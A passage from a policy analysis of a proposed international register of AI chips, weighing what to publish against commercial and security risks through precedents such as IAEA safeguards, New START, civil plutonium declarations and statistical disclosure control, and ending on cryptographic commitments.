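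The timing fits this explanation only partly. In the year after the 2015 restrictions, China's entries more than quadrupled, and a machine with Chinese-designed processors took first place. The number of entries barely fell in the first year after the 2019 restrictions and dropped steeply only after 2021. By then the restrictions covered more chip designers, some of which depended on factories outside China, so owners may have had more to hide.

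Much of the fall also has innocent explanations. Many of the Chinese entries in 2019 were fairly ordinary clusters at internet companies, which manufacturers such as Lenovo had submitted. Machines like these drop off the list within a few years as faster ones arrive, so the number shrinks quickly once manufacturers stop submitting new ones. Export controls also made new machines harder to build. And some American companies don't bother to take part, although they face no such sanctions. For example, SpaceXAI's Colossus was missing from the November 2024 list.

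None of this explains why China's best machines are missing. By 2021 it reportedly had two that could perform about 10^18 operations per second, which would have put them at or near the top of the list. Neither appeared, although a Chinese team won a major supercomputing prize that year for work on one of them. The owners let scientists write about that machine but didn't submit an official result. Fear of further sanctions is a plausible reason, and it probably explains the missing top machines better than it explains the fall in the total.

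A chip register would differ from TOP500 because the law could require owners to report. But American or European law couldn't make a cluster in China report, so the Chinese government would have to agree to the reporting. It has also stopped its voluntary declarations of civilian plutonium.

### What competitors could learn

DIGITALEUROPE argued that competitors could work out an operator's hardware and services from the number of racks in a data centre, especially if they also had other figures. This is quite plausible. If a site has 10 megawatts of computing equipment in 1,000 racks, each rack uses 10 kilowatts, which is typical of ordinary servers. If the same power goes into 80 racks, each uses 125 kilowatts, and the site almost certainly runs AI chips.

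Microsoft made a different argument in its submission, which Landmark Chambers quotes. It wrote that figures for energy use and data traffic would show competitors where demand was strongest and therefore where to invest. That could cost Microsoft money, but its customers might benefit if more companies competed for their business. Owners may therefore resist disclosure that harms them even when the public has no reason to want secrecy.

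Listed companies already publish their capital spending, so a yearly total for one of the largest would probably add little to what its competitors can already estimate. More detailed entries could cost owners more. If the register showed that a cloud company had 50,000 chips and had rented out only 30,000, customers would know that it was keen to rent out the other 20,000 and could demand a lower price. At a usual price of $2 an hour per chip, a 10% discount on those 20,000 would cost the company about $35 million over a year.

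Suppliers could also gain from a public register. Nvidia knows how many of its chips it has sold to a customer, but it may not know how many the customer has bought from its rivals. If the register showed that the customer had few alternatives, the customer would be in a weaker position when it next negotiated a price.

#### Whether open figures could help companies coordinate

Publication could also hurt customers by reducing competition. When a few companies dominate a market, each may hold back on expansion to keep prices high, as long as it can see that the others are doing the same. Suppose each cloud company earns $10 million a quarter if all of them hold back. One that secretly expands earns $16 million a quarter until the others notice, after which they all expand and each earns $6 million.

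Over two years, or eight quarters, a company that expands gains $6 million for each quarter it goes unnoticed and loses $4 million for each quarter after that. If other companies notice after one quarter, it gains $6 million and loses $28 million, so it would do better not to expand. If they notice after six, it gains $36 million and loses $8 million. Expanding is profitable if the company can stay unnoticed for more than about three of the eight quarters. That would be much harder with a register that shows every purchase within a week than with one that publishes yearly totals.

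In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual companies charged for ready-mixed concrete. The authority hoped to encourage competition, but prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. Economists who studied the case concluded that publication had probably helped the companies coordinate.

The Danish concrete case is a weaker guide to AI chips because the Danish authority published prices, while a chip register would publish quantities. The big AI companies also seem much more eager to outbuild one another than to limit how much they build. The risk that they would hold back would grow if demand slowed and they had spare chips.

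### What would make owners report

An owner who cares only about money will report honestly if disclosure costs less than the expected penalty for hiding:

*D* < *p* × *F*

An owner has a financial reason to report if disclosure costs less than the penalty for hiding multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Publication raises the cost of disclosure, but it may also raise the chance of getting caught, because more people can spot a false entry. Suppose disclosure to officials costs an owner $200,000 and the registrar has a 10% chance of catching an owner who hides. A penalty above $2 million is then enough. If a public register raises the cost to $1 million and the chance to 15%, the penalty has to exceed about $6.7 million. In this example, a public register could still get honest reports, but it would need a penalty more than three times as large.

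A legal duty to report achieves little without enforcement, as the EU database shows. The Commission's rating scheme doesn't yet include audits, although Linklaters notes that a later review could add some. The consultants in Brussels also didn't have a reliable list of the data centres that ought to report. A chip registrar would have an advantage here, because manufacturers would tell it who had bought their chips.

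The deposit in the non-profit proposal would give owners a reason to report even to a public register, since they have to be on it to get their money back. A holder of 10,000 chips at $40,000 each would get back $4 million a year for five years. If public disclosure cost it $1 million a year, it would still be better off reporting, and the registrar wouldn't have to catch anyone. Declaring only 6,000 chips would lose the holder $1.6 million a year in refunds, which is also worse than reporting them all.

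A deposit does much less to stop an owner from using a front company, which could collect the refund on its behalf. The owner would then lose money only if an audit exposed the arrangement. Suppose each yearly audit has a 10% chance of exposing it, and the owner would then forfeit the remaining deposit. In the first year the owner would risk $20 million, so its expected loss would be $2 million, more than the $1 million it saves by hiding. By the fifth year only $4 million would remain, and the expected loss of $400,000 would be less than the savings. The registrar would need fines as well, especially for older chips.

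The non-profit proposal would allow owners who repeatedly break the rules to be cut off from new chips worldwide, which is a serious threat to a company that has to keep buying them. A cloud company that missed one generation of chips could lose its customers to rivals, which would cost it far more than any deposit. But a company that American sanctions already stop from buying these chips has little left to lose from a cut-off, and a public entry could expose the suppliers it still has.

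## How nuclear, hazardous-site, infrastructure and internet registers decide what to publish

The non-profit proposal cites two precedents for full publication. Anyone can look up where the world's nuclear power reactors are and who holds a block of internet addresses, even when the holder is an army. Both claims are correct, but neither record covers the closest equivalent to AI chips.

### Nuclear power reactors

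The IAEA set up its reactor list, the Power Reactor Information System (PRIS), in 1969. According to the agency's *What is PRIS*, the list covers each reactor's status, location, owner, operator, suppliers and design, along with its monthly electricity output and losses from outages. Anyone can see general statistics, and registered users can produce their own reports. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in 2026 the agency launched a new public site where anyone can explore decades of operating data and customise reports. The database gets more than a million visits a year.

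Reactor operators have a good reason to take part in PRIS, the IAEA's reactor database, because they can compare their plants with others. The IAEA gives the example of a Chinese research institute that uses PRIS to develop its own performance indicators. A power station in China hardly competes with one in Canada, so its owner loses little by sharing data, but AI companies do compete across borders.

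States choose who supplies the data, so PRIS depends on their cooperation. China began building the CFR-600, a reactor that can produce plutonium as well as electricity, in December 2017. In May 2021 it still hadn't added its new reactors of this type to the database, according to Al Jazeera's *Concerns grow over China nuclear reactors shrouded in mystery*. The first one now has an entry, which the World Nuclear Association reproduces. The entry gives the owner, operator and construction start date, but no electricity output. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues write in *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* that the reactor reportedly started up in 2023, but they can't tell from satellite images whether it is running normally or only being tested.

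PRIS is a reasonable precedent for publishing the owner and location of a large data centre, which, like a power reactor, is an expensive building that neighbours and satellites can see. It is a much weaker precedent for publishing the address of a small cluster or the number of chips in any building.

### Nuclear material

The uranium and plutonium inside nuclear plants are the closer equivalent of the chips. Somebody could divert this material, so inspectors count it, and the IAEA keeps the detailed counts confidential. Under the IAEA's model agreement for Non-Proliferation Treaty members without nuclear weapons, the agency may not publish what it learns or pass it to any state, organisation or person. It can, however, give its Board of Governors, a group of member states, the details needed for the agency to do its job. It can also publish summaries of the material if the board decides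 to and the states concerned agree. A state can keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises and have inspectors read it there.

One reason for the secrecy is commercial. The model agreement requires the agency to protect industrial secrets. A company that asks the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, for confidentiality has to identify the sensitive passages and explain its reasons, and the NRC considers the company's competitive position.

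Even so, the agency publishes some of the safeguards record. An annex to the IAEA's *The Annual Report for 2019* (2020) lists the facilities under safeguards by name and place, including 125 in Japan and 67 in Germany. It places Iran's Fordow enrichment plant 20 kilometres north-east of Qom. The agency publishes amounts of material by type of agreement, as an IAEA annex for 2018 shows, and the 2019 list doesn't give them for each site. For states with nuclear weapons, the agency lists the safeguarded facilities but not the number of inspections, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024).

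A chip registrar that copied this arrangement would publish the name and town of each declared data centre, but give chip counts only as totals for groups of countries.

Iran thinks the IAEA already publishes too much. In a letter the agency circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), Iran's ambassador objected to reports that gave amounts of nuclear material in grams and described how plants were built and run. The ambassador argued that Iran's arrangement with the IAEA lets the agency publish only a list of facilities and totals in "effective kilograms", a unit that puts different nuclear materials on one scale, much as H100-equivalents do for chips. The ambassador also claimed that the agency's board needs Iran's consent before it releases a report on Iran. Under that rule, a state that inspectors suspect of cheating could block publication of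 the evidence.

According to a complaint in the letter, more than 1,000 people can use the website that distributes the confidential reports to member states, and the press often gets the reports before the board meets. If each of 1,000 users independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking a report in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015), marked "For official use only", is posted on an outside law blog. In early 2026 PBS described a confidential report on Iran, and anyone can now read the IAEA (2026) report online. A chip register that every treaty state could read would probably leak too.

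Iran also feared that leaked details would help someone attack its nuclear sites, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed them. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said only the IAEA had known the location of the first plant struck, which made fuel plates for a research reactor (Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility* (2025)). If he meant the fuel-plate plant in Isfahan, the IAEA had already named it and its city in its 2019 list, but not the building.

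In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. According to RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, Iran's conditions for resuming included the security of its nuclear sites and scientists. The bombing of those sites is enough to explain the suspension, so the suspension is weak evidence that publication makes states stop cooperating.

### Internet addresses

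The proposal's other precedent, the register of internet addresses, does include military holders. Five regional registries hand out the addresses in blocks, and the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which supplies the registries, publishes a list of the largest blocks, each with about 16.8 million addresses. The holders on that list include several parts of the US Department of Defense, Britain's Ministry of Defence, Apple and Ford. The regional registries also publish the holder's postal address and contacts for reporting faults or abuse.

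Records of who holds each internet address are public mainly because network engineers need them. If two networks used the same address, traffic could go to the wrong one, and an engineer whose network is under attack has to know whom to call. This reason doesn't apply to a register of chip owners, because chips work even when nobody knows who owns them.

Individuals get more privacy than organisations. The North American registry lets an internet provider replace a residential customer's name with a label such as "Private Customer" and leave out the street address. The registers of domain names, such as those ending in .com, used to show most owners' contact details. In 2018, when the EU's data-protection law took effect, many of the companies that sell the names hid individual owners' details. The address registries still name the organisations that hold blocks.

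A register entry doesn't show what equipment uses the addresses. The postal address may be an office thousands of kilometres from the machines, and millions of addresses may not be used by any machine. In January 2021, for example, a little-known Florida company began telling other networks to send it traffic for unused addresses held by the Pentagon. By April it was handling about 175 million of them, roughly 4% of all addresses of the older and still common type. Engineers noticed the change in public routing data and could see from the registers who held the addresses. The Pentagon then said it was running a pilot project to look for unauthorised use and security weaknesses.

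That episode is a good argument for publishing holders' names, because outsiders spotted something odd without learning much about the Pentagon's computers. But it doesn't support publishing sites or chip numbers, because address registers contain nothing comparable.

### Warheads under New START

When the United States and Russia negotiated the New START treaty, signed in 2010, they had to decide what to publish about weapons that each side wanted to count. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Twice a year, each gave the other detailed data on the missiles, launchers and bombers at each of its bases. Missiles and bombers had unique identifiers, and inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to check the data.

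The treaty let both governments publish the main totals. Each could also publish details of its own forces, but needed the other government's agreement to publish details of that government's forces. Geographic coordinates, unique identifiers and site diagrams had to stay confidential unless both agreed to release them. The United States published figures for its own bases, but the public got only totals for Russia.

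In September 2022 the United States declared 1,420 warheads and Russia 1,549. Readers could compare these figures with the limit but couldn't check them. They also had to know that each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. A published total of H100-equivalents would also depend on counting rules, such as whether to measure speed in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic.

Under an earlier treaty, START I, the public could see figures for individual Russian bases. American officials still received those figures under New START, but the public no longer did.

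Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data. That May, the United States published its own new totals and urged Russia to do the same, but Russia didn't. The treaty expired in February 2026. Publishing totals had required little extra trust while the two countries exchanged data privately, but the published totals couldn't replace that exchange after it broke down.

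### Civil plutonium

Several governments publish how much civilian plutonium they hold, although no treaty requires it. Talks began in 1992, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, and nine governments adopted common guidelines in 1997: Belgium, Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998) gives the purpose of publication as transparency and public understanding. Each government promised to publish its national totals every year, rounded to 100 kilograms. The form has separate entries for plutonium at different kinds of sites, such as reprocessing plants and fuel factories, but governments don't have to name the sites.

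The governments declared about 379 tonnes for the end of 2024, of which only 146 were under international safeguards, according to *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. Readers mostly have to trust the governments' figures for the rest.

They can still make some checks. Japan says it has about 21.7 tonnes of plutonium in Britain and 14.1 tonnes in France. Britain reports storing 24.1 tonnes of foreign plutonium and France 14.45 tonnes, so both totals are large enough to include Japan's. If Japan had claimed 30 tonnes in Britain, at least one country's figure would have been wrong. Chip totals could allow a similar check if each country published how many chips its companies owned abroad and how many foreign-owned chips it hosted, but the check would fail if two governments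 agreed on the same false number.

Governments also decide what counts as civilian. China and Russia said in 1997 that they would include plutonium no longer needed for defence in their declarations only after transferring it to peaceful uses. A state could similarly keep a cluster out of a published civilian total by calling it military.

The practice has spread slowly. In 1997 six of the nine governments said that highly enriched uranium, which is also used in nuclear weapons, should have similar guidelines. IPFM lists only Germany, France and Britain as including civilian figures for it in their latest reports.

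#### What happened to China's declarations

China declared 40.9 kilograms of plutonium for the end of 2016, which was more exact than the guidelines required, but by March 2026 it had submitted none of the next eight yearly reports. Eight missing reports in a row are much harder to explain as delay, although other governments miss deadlines too. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, found that Britain and the United States hadn't submitted their 2023 reports by March 2025, and IPFM notes that the American one never arrived.

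China stopped reporting around the time it began building two plants to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation credits a private American group with finding the plants in satellite images.

Outsiders can estimate what the new facilities could produce, but not how much plutonium China has. Albright and colleagues based their estimate for the CFR-600 on a French reactor with twice the power, which was designed to make 330 kilograms of high-quality plutonium a year. That suggests about 165 kilograms a year for the CFR-600, while scaling up from a smaller Japanese reactor gives 130. One year's production could be three to four times the total stock that China last declared. It would still be small beside China's military stock, which IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) puts at about 3 tonnes.

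None of this shows that China plans to use the reactor for weapons. The nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig told The Japan Times (2023) that the programme could be purely civilian, but that the end of the declarations made him nervous. A state that stops reporting can alarm a rival even if its reasons are innocent. The more practical problem for a chip register is that a state can leave a voluntary scheme just when its figures begin to matter.

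### Chemical-accident plans in the United States

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires American companies to tell local officials and residents about hazardous chemicals. The public can ask how much of a chemical a site holds, and the answer is usually a range, but the owner can have the chemical's exact location on the site withheld.

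A 1990 law went further by requiring plants with large amounts of especially dangerous substances to file accident plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and by making those plans public. A plan lists the site, its owner, and its chemicals and their quantities, and describes past accidents and safety measures. Its worst-case scenario estimates how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach and how many people live within that distance.

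The first plans were due in June 1999, and the EPA had intended to put them online. Security officials warned that terrorists could use a national database to find the plants where an attack would endanger the most people. Congress responded that August with a law that temporarily blocked release of the scenarios and ordered two assessments. In April 2000 the Justice Department concluded that posting them online would increase the risk of attack. The EPA concluded that disclosure would encourage companies to reduce the risk of accidents. Both conclusions could easily be right, because the same figures can help an attacker choose a plant and lead its neighbours to demand safety improvements.

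The government compromised by opening at least 50 reading rooms. Visitors have to show identification and sign in, and can take notes but not photocopies. Each month, a visitor can read the scenarios for up to ten plants anywhere in the country, plus those for plants near their home or workplace. At that rate, one reader would need nearly a century to get through about 12,000 plants. A hundred readers could do it in a year, but each would leave a record of their name.

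People can also check whether an address might lie in a plant's danger zone without seeing the plan. Emergency workers have fuller access, and the 1999 law provides for researchers to get it too. A company can still publish its own scenario.

After the attacks of September 2001, the EPA also removed the less sensitive parts of the plans from its website, although people could still request them. In 2024 it opened an online tool that showed plants' locations, chemicals and accident histories, but not the worst-case scenarios. Industry groups said the tool could help attackers, and the EPA withdrew it in 2025. By then campaigners had obtained much of the same data through freedom-of-information requests and posted it themselves. Taking down the official copy probably inconvenienced ordinary readers more than determined attackers, as with the geographical data in RAND's study.

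A public register listing the number of chips at each site would let readers rank targets in the way security officials feared. It would benefit nearby residents less than a register of hazardous sites does, because chips don't pose a toxic risk to them. Residents have better reasons to ask about a data centre's generators, water and noise, which a list of chips wouldn't cover.

### Australia's critical infrastructure

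Australia has a national register of critical infrastructure owners, and the law bars its publication. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 created the register, which at first covered electricity, gas, water and ports. Amendments in 2021 and 2022 extended the law to 11 sectors, including data storage and processing. Some data centres that serve governments or critical businesses now have to report, so an Australian AI data centre could already be on the register.

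Owners with a stake of at least 10%, and others who can influence or control an asset, have to report who they are and how much control they have. Operators report where the asset is, what area it serves and who runs it. Both generally have 30 days to report a change. Officials can share the information for certain purposes, including with other parts of government, but the act requires the department that keeps the register to keep it from becoming public. Anyone who discloses protected information without permission can go to prison for up to two years.

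The government wanted the register so that it could detect foreign owners who might use their position for spying, sabotage or political pressure. It gave national security and commercial sensitivity as the reasons for secrecy. Even the existence of some entries is secret, because a minister can privately declare an asset critical if revealing its importance would endanger national security.

It is easier to justify hiding how important an asset is than hiding who owns it. Many people already know who owns a port or power company, and its accounts may list the main shareholders. Publishing the full register would also reveal less visible owners and show which operators depend on one another. But the Australian government can screen foreign investors without the public's help, while a chip registrar looking for front companies may need it.

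A 2024 amendment made it easier for companies to share protected information when doing so would cause no serious harm, but the register is still closed.

Like Australia, the United States limits what it publishes from a sensitive register. Its programme for registering laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens and toxins records what each laboratory handles, who has access and how it keeps the material secure. Federal officials publish totals but can't release a list of which laboratory holds what. McKernon and colleagues, who recommend a confidential registry of AI models, cite this programme.

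### Comparing the registers

| Register | Existence | Owner | Site | Quantity | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIS | Public | Public | Public | Electrical capacity and output public; no fuel stocks | No security details |
| IAEA safeguards records | List of facilities public | State public; site's owner not listed | Usually town only | Public only in broad totals | Design details confidential |
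| Internet address registries | Public | Public, except some individuals | Office address only | Number of addresses public, not machines | Not recorded |
| New START | Public in totals | Public (the state) | US bases public; Russian bases confidential | Totals public | Coordinates and site diagrams confidential |
| Civil plutonium declarations | Public in totals | Public (the state) | Type of place only | Rounded national totals public | Not recorded |
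| US chemical-accident plans | Public | Public | Public | Public on request | Worst-case scenarios mostly in reading rooms |
| Australian infrastructure register | Closed | Closed | Closed | Mostly not recorded | Closed |

Most of these registers publish either the location of something sensitive or the amount, but not both. The IAEA names nuclear plants without publishing how much material each one holds, and governments declare how much plutonium they have without naming the storage sites. A chip register entry that gave both the building and the number of chips in it would reveal more than either of these. Officials restrict details in the registers that would help someone plan an attack.

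The chemical plans are the main exception, because the public can learn both a plant's location and the quantities of chemicals it holds. American figures for missile bases are another, although the bases' locations were already widely known. PRIS gives a reactor's site and electrical capacity, but publishing that capacity is more like publishing a data centre's megawatts than its chip count.

These registers usually publish owners' names more readily than quantities, as many company-ownership registers did before the EU ruling. Australia's closed list is the clearest exception. The EU's data-centre database also keeps each site's data confidential, even though many operators advertise their locations.

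The international registers also depend partly on states' consent. The IAEA's rules and New START both gave states a say over what others could publish about them, and the plutonium declarations are voluntary. A national legislature can order a chip owner to accept publication, as Congress did with chemical plants, but an international registrar would probably have to persuade each state first.

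## Ways to publish part of a register or prove facts about it

If a registrar can't persuade states to accept full publication, it could still publish part of the register. It could also keep the entries private and publish a short code that would reveal any later changes to them.

### Open fields, delays and approved researchers

The registrar could split its entries into separate public lists, to let outsiders look for hidden projects without giving attackers a list of targets. One list would name owners and tenants and give a rough number of chips. Another would give the sites of large data centres without naming the tenants. A saboteur who read both wouldn't learn which building a developer depends on, and a thief wouldn't find the small sites.

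Readers could still link owners to buildings if the two lists were too exact. If one list showed Halden Labs with 20,000 B300 chips and the other showed a building near Zaragoza with the same number, anyone could match them. If both lists gave only a range of 10,000 to 50,000 chips, and forty buildings fell within it, readers could only guess which building held Halden's chips.

Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for European statistical offices, discusses a survey of innovation at companies. Even without names, someone with a public business register could recognise a company from its industry, region, turnover and number of employees. One plan for releasing the data therefore used broad industry codes, gave countries instead of regions, and sorted companies into three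 size classes. The largest chip owners would be harder to disguise, because a nameless entry for 5 million H100-equivalents could only be Google's.

Delaying release mainly addresses the worry about commercial rivals. A competitor who learned in September that Halden's lease had ended in March would be too late to outbid it. Old figures are also a poor guide to the present. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a six-month-old total would show about 55% of the current stock, and a year-old total 30%. Growth may have slowed, because *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

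Delaying publication gives little protection against attackers, because the buildings stay where they are. It most hurts anyone hoping to stop a hidden project, since a 90-day training run would be over before a six-month delay ended. The non-profit proposal, *OHGOOD*, also suggests dropping old generations of chips from the register as they become obsolete. The registrar could then publish the last entries for those chips, but an evader might find the list useful, because older chips can still contribute to a training run split among many sites.

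Approved researchers could see much more. Statistical offices already let them analyse detailed records in secure laboratories, where staff check the results before releasing them. An economist could use exact holdings to measure how concentrated compute is and publish only percentages, without exposing the entries to burglars or most competitors.

The same check on results would hinder investigators, though, because staff would stop them from naming a suspected front company. A laboratory for chip data would need another way for them to report such findings, for example to the registrar, who would have to answer each one within a month. Approved access also excludes people who don't know they have anything to look for, and applications can take months, as they have for some company registers in the EU.

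### How totals give away single owners

Publishing only totals by country would show voters roughly how much compute their country has, and could calm a rival that had feared a larger number. It wouldn't help outsiders find a front company, because they would have no individual entries to check. The totals can also reveal more than the registrar intends.

Suppose a registrar reports that a country has 90,000 AI chips, of which cloud companies hold 64,000 and universities 6,000. It withholds the figure for carmakers because only one carmaker has any. Readers can work it out anyway:

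90,000 − 64,000 − 6,000 = 20,000

The registrar therefore has to withhold a second figure, a step statisticians call secondary suppression. Withholding the universities' figure would do little to hide the carmaker's, because most readers would guess that universities have few chips and that the carmaker has most of the remaining 26,000. Withholding the cloud companies' figure would hide it, but readers would lose the number most of them wanted.

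Subtracting one date's total from another's can have the same effect. If the total rises from 90,000 to 110,000 in the week that a company opens a new data centre, readers can guess the size of the data centre. Yearly totals are safer because they combine many purchases.

Large owners can learn more from a published national total than other readers can, because they can subtract their own chips from it. Suppose a country has 500,000 chips. Company A has 260,000, company B has 220,000, and ten small holders share the other 20,000. B can subtract its own chips from the total and learn that A has at most 280,000, which is only 7.7% more than A's actual holding.

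Statistical agencies face this problem whenever they publish figures such as company turnover. They use several rules to decide which totals to withhold:

| Rule | Withhold the total if | Result for the 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number | Fewer than three holders contribute to it | Publish: there are 12 |
| One-company dominance, at 90% | The largest holder has more than 90% | Publish: A has 52% |
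| Two-company dominance, at 90% | The two largest have more than 90% | Withhold: they have 96% |
| *p*% rule, at 10% | Everyone except the two largest has less than 10% as many chips as the largest | Withhold: they have 7.7% as many |

Hundepool and colleagues recommend the *p*% rule. If *X* is the total and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two largest holdings, the agency withholds the total when:

*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁

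The left side is the error B makes when it estimates A's holding by subtracting its own from the total, so the rule ensures that the estimate is at least *p*% too high. Requiring at least three holders only prevents exact calculation. A rule based only on the largest company's share doesn't account for B's ability to estimate A's holding.

Agencies keep the value of *p* secret because a company could use it to narrow its estimate of a rival's holdings. Suppose B's subtraction showed that a rival had at most 330,000 chips. If B knew that *p* was 10, it could lower that limit to 300,000, because the registrar would have withheld the total if the rival had more. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the registrar withheld a figure under the rule or to protect a friend.

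The registrar also has to know which companies share an owner. If Tarn Leasing split its chips among ten subsidiaries, a country where those subsidiaries owned every chip would appear to have ten holders and would pass the minimum-number rule. Hundepool and colleagues therefore tell agencies to combine a company's branches before applying any rule. To do this, a chip registrar would need the names of beneficial owners, even if it never published them.

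An agency can publish a total that would expose some owners if those owners agree. In the example, both A and B would have to agree, because A could subtract its own chips from the total and estimate B's holding to within about 9%. European trade statistics protect only companies that ask for it, partly because applying the usual rules to everyone would leave so much of the tables blank. If a chip register did the same, many owners would probably ask for protection.

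#### Why concentrated ownership makes this harder

A total for the whole world would easily pass these rules, as would a total for the five big American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google has about 25% of the world's AI compute and the five together have 71%. Even if the second-largest company had as much as Google, the other three would have 21%, or 84% as much as Google.

If the registrar breaks the totals down, they can reveal roughly how many chips a single company owns. Google owns most of the world's TPUs, so a total for TPUs would be close to Google's own holding. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. If it became the only other large owner, each company could subtract its own TPUs from the total to estimate how many the other had. Totals by country would reveal holdings in the same way wherever one or two cloud companies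 own most of the chips.

Figures that companies publish themselves make it easier to work out other companies' holdings from a total. Readers could subtract CoreWeave's published number of GPUs from any total that includes it. Hundepool and colleagues describe a total for 100 companies, 99 of which have to publish their figures because they are listed on the stock market. Anyone could calculate the remaining company's figure, but an agency that guarded against every such case would publish very little.

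The US economic census shows how much data can be withheld. The Census Bureau replaces a figure with the letter D when it has very few contributors or when one or two dominate it. In a presentation for the bureau, Wang (2015) put the number withheld for these reasons at about a million in each of 18 sectors, before any secondary suppression.

Rounding loses less information. If the registrar rounded the total of 500,000 chips to the nearest 100,000, B would know only that the total was between 450,000 and 550,000. B's upper limit for A's holding would rise from 280,000 to 330,000, which is 27% above A's actual holding. Agencies can also add small random errors, known as noise, to their figures.

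The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect in June, makes rounding, grouping and ranges the preferred methods, allows suppression as a last resort and bans noise. The department's Bureau of Economic Analysis was about to start using noise for company data but switched to grouping and rounding, which it says lets it publish more. But Brookings reports that many experts expect the ban to lead to more suppression and less detail.

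The order covers only the Census Bureau and BEA, so it wouldn't stop the department's export-control bureau or an international registrar from adding noise to chip totals. Noisy totals would be good enough for voters, who need only a rough figure. But the noise would make it harder to use the totals to look for missing chips, because people checking them couldn't tell the deliberate error from a real gap.

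### Committing to entries without showing them

A registrar can also keep its entries secret now and prove later that nobody has changed them. It does this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of the text gives a completely different one. With a good modern hash function, nobody has a practical way to recover the text from its hash or to find two texts with the same hash.

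A hash of "Tarn Leasing, 20,000 chips" would not hide much by itself. A competitor could hash the same words with every number up to a million and see which one matched. The registrar therefore adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many entries into one. The registrar hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left. Here is a register with four entries. The hashes are invented and have four characters, whereas a real one often has 64:

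| Step | What the registrar hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | Tarn Leasing, 20,000 chips, random number | a71c |
| Entry 2 | A cloud company, 35,000 chips, random number | 09fe |
| Entry 3 | A university, 8,000 chips, random number | d3b8 |
| Entry 4 | An AI developer, 60,000 chips, random number | 562a |
| Entries 1 and 2 | a71c09fe | 4be0 |
| Entries 3 and 4 | d3b8562a | c915 |
| Whole register | 4be0c915 | 7f2d |

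The registrar publishes only 7f2d. Months later, a bank considering a loan asks Tarn to prove how many chips it had registered. Tarn shows the bank its entry and random number, along with the hashes 09fe and c915. The bank hashes the entry and gets a71c, joins this to 09fe and gets 4be0, and joins that to c915 and gets 7f2d. This matches the published value, and the bank learns nothing about the other three owners except that they exist.

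If Tarn claimed to have registered 30,000 chips, the bank would get a different hash at the first step and would not end up with 7f2d. The same mismatch would occur if the registrar quietly altered an entry. In a register of a million entries, a holder would need to show only 20 other hashes to prove its own entry.

#### A sealed declaration for North Korea

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a scheme of this kind for talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wanted a complete list of sites at the start, but North Korea feared that the list would show the United States what to bomb if the talks failed. Under the scheme, North Korea would write the full list, publish one hash, and open the sites one at a time as the talks progressed.

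The outer layer of each site's entry would give the facility's type, coordinates and status, along with a hash of an inner layer listing quantities of weapons and material. North Korea could open the outer layer first and the inner one shortly before an inspection. The entry would also include a random number chosen by the inspectors, to prove that North Korea hadn't prepared the entry before they chose the number.

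The scheme also deals with sites left off the list. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over the map, with points roughly a mile apart, and give each of the 151,200 points its own place in the tree. Only 100 to 200 of them would contain a site, and the rest would be commitments to an empty entry. If American intelligence suspected a building, the United States would name the grid point, and North Korea would have to reveal the entry for that point. If the entry was empty, inspectors would visit the building.

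If North Korea had declared 200 sites and falsified 20 of the entries, inspectors who opened 20 entries at random would have an 89% chance of finding at least one false one. If North Korea chose the order, as it might insist on doing, it could leave the false entries until last.

A chip register could work similarly. States that feared a first strike on their data centres would not have to hand over every address at once, and the published hash would not reveal any of them. A grid of the same fineness for the whole world would have about 233 million points. The registrar would have to limit requests to open points, because a reader who could open any of them could eventually map every data centre.

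Philippe and colleagues suggest making a new commitment at regular intervals, with each one including a hash of the one before. A registrar that did this every week could still correct mistakes, but it couldn't hide the corrections. This would help an auditor who suspected it of favouring a company. It would also make delayed release more trustworthy, because readers could check that nobody had edited the entries while they were closed.

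The main technical risk is that someone will break the hash function. Researchers have already produced two different documents with the same hash under an older function, SHA-1. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several functions so that the commitment holds as long as one of them remains unbroken. Rival states could each choose a function they trust.

### Proving facts about closed entries

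A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A registrar could use one to prove that its closed entries add up to its published total.

Part of this needs only a different kind of commitment. The registrar hides each number of chips *x* by publishing:

*C* = *g*^*x* × *h*^*r*

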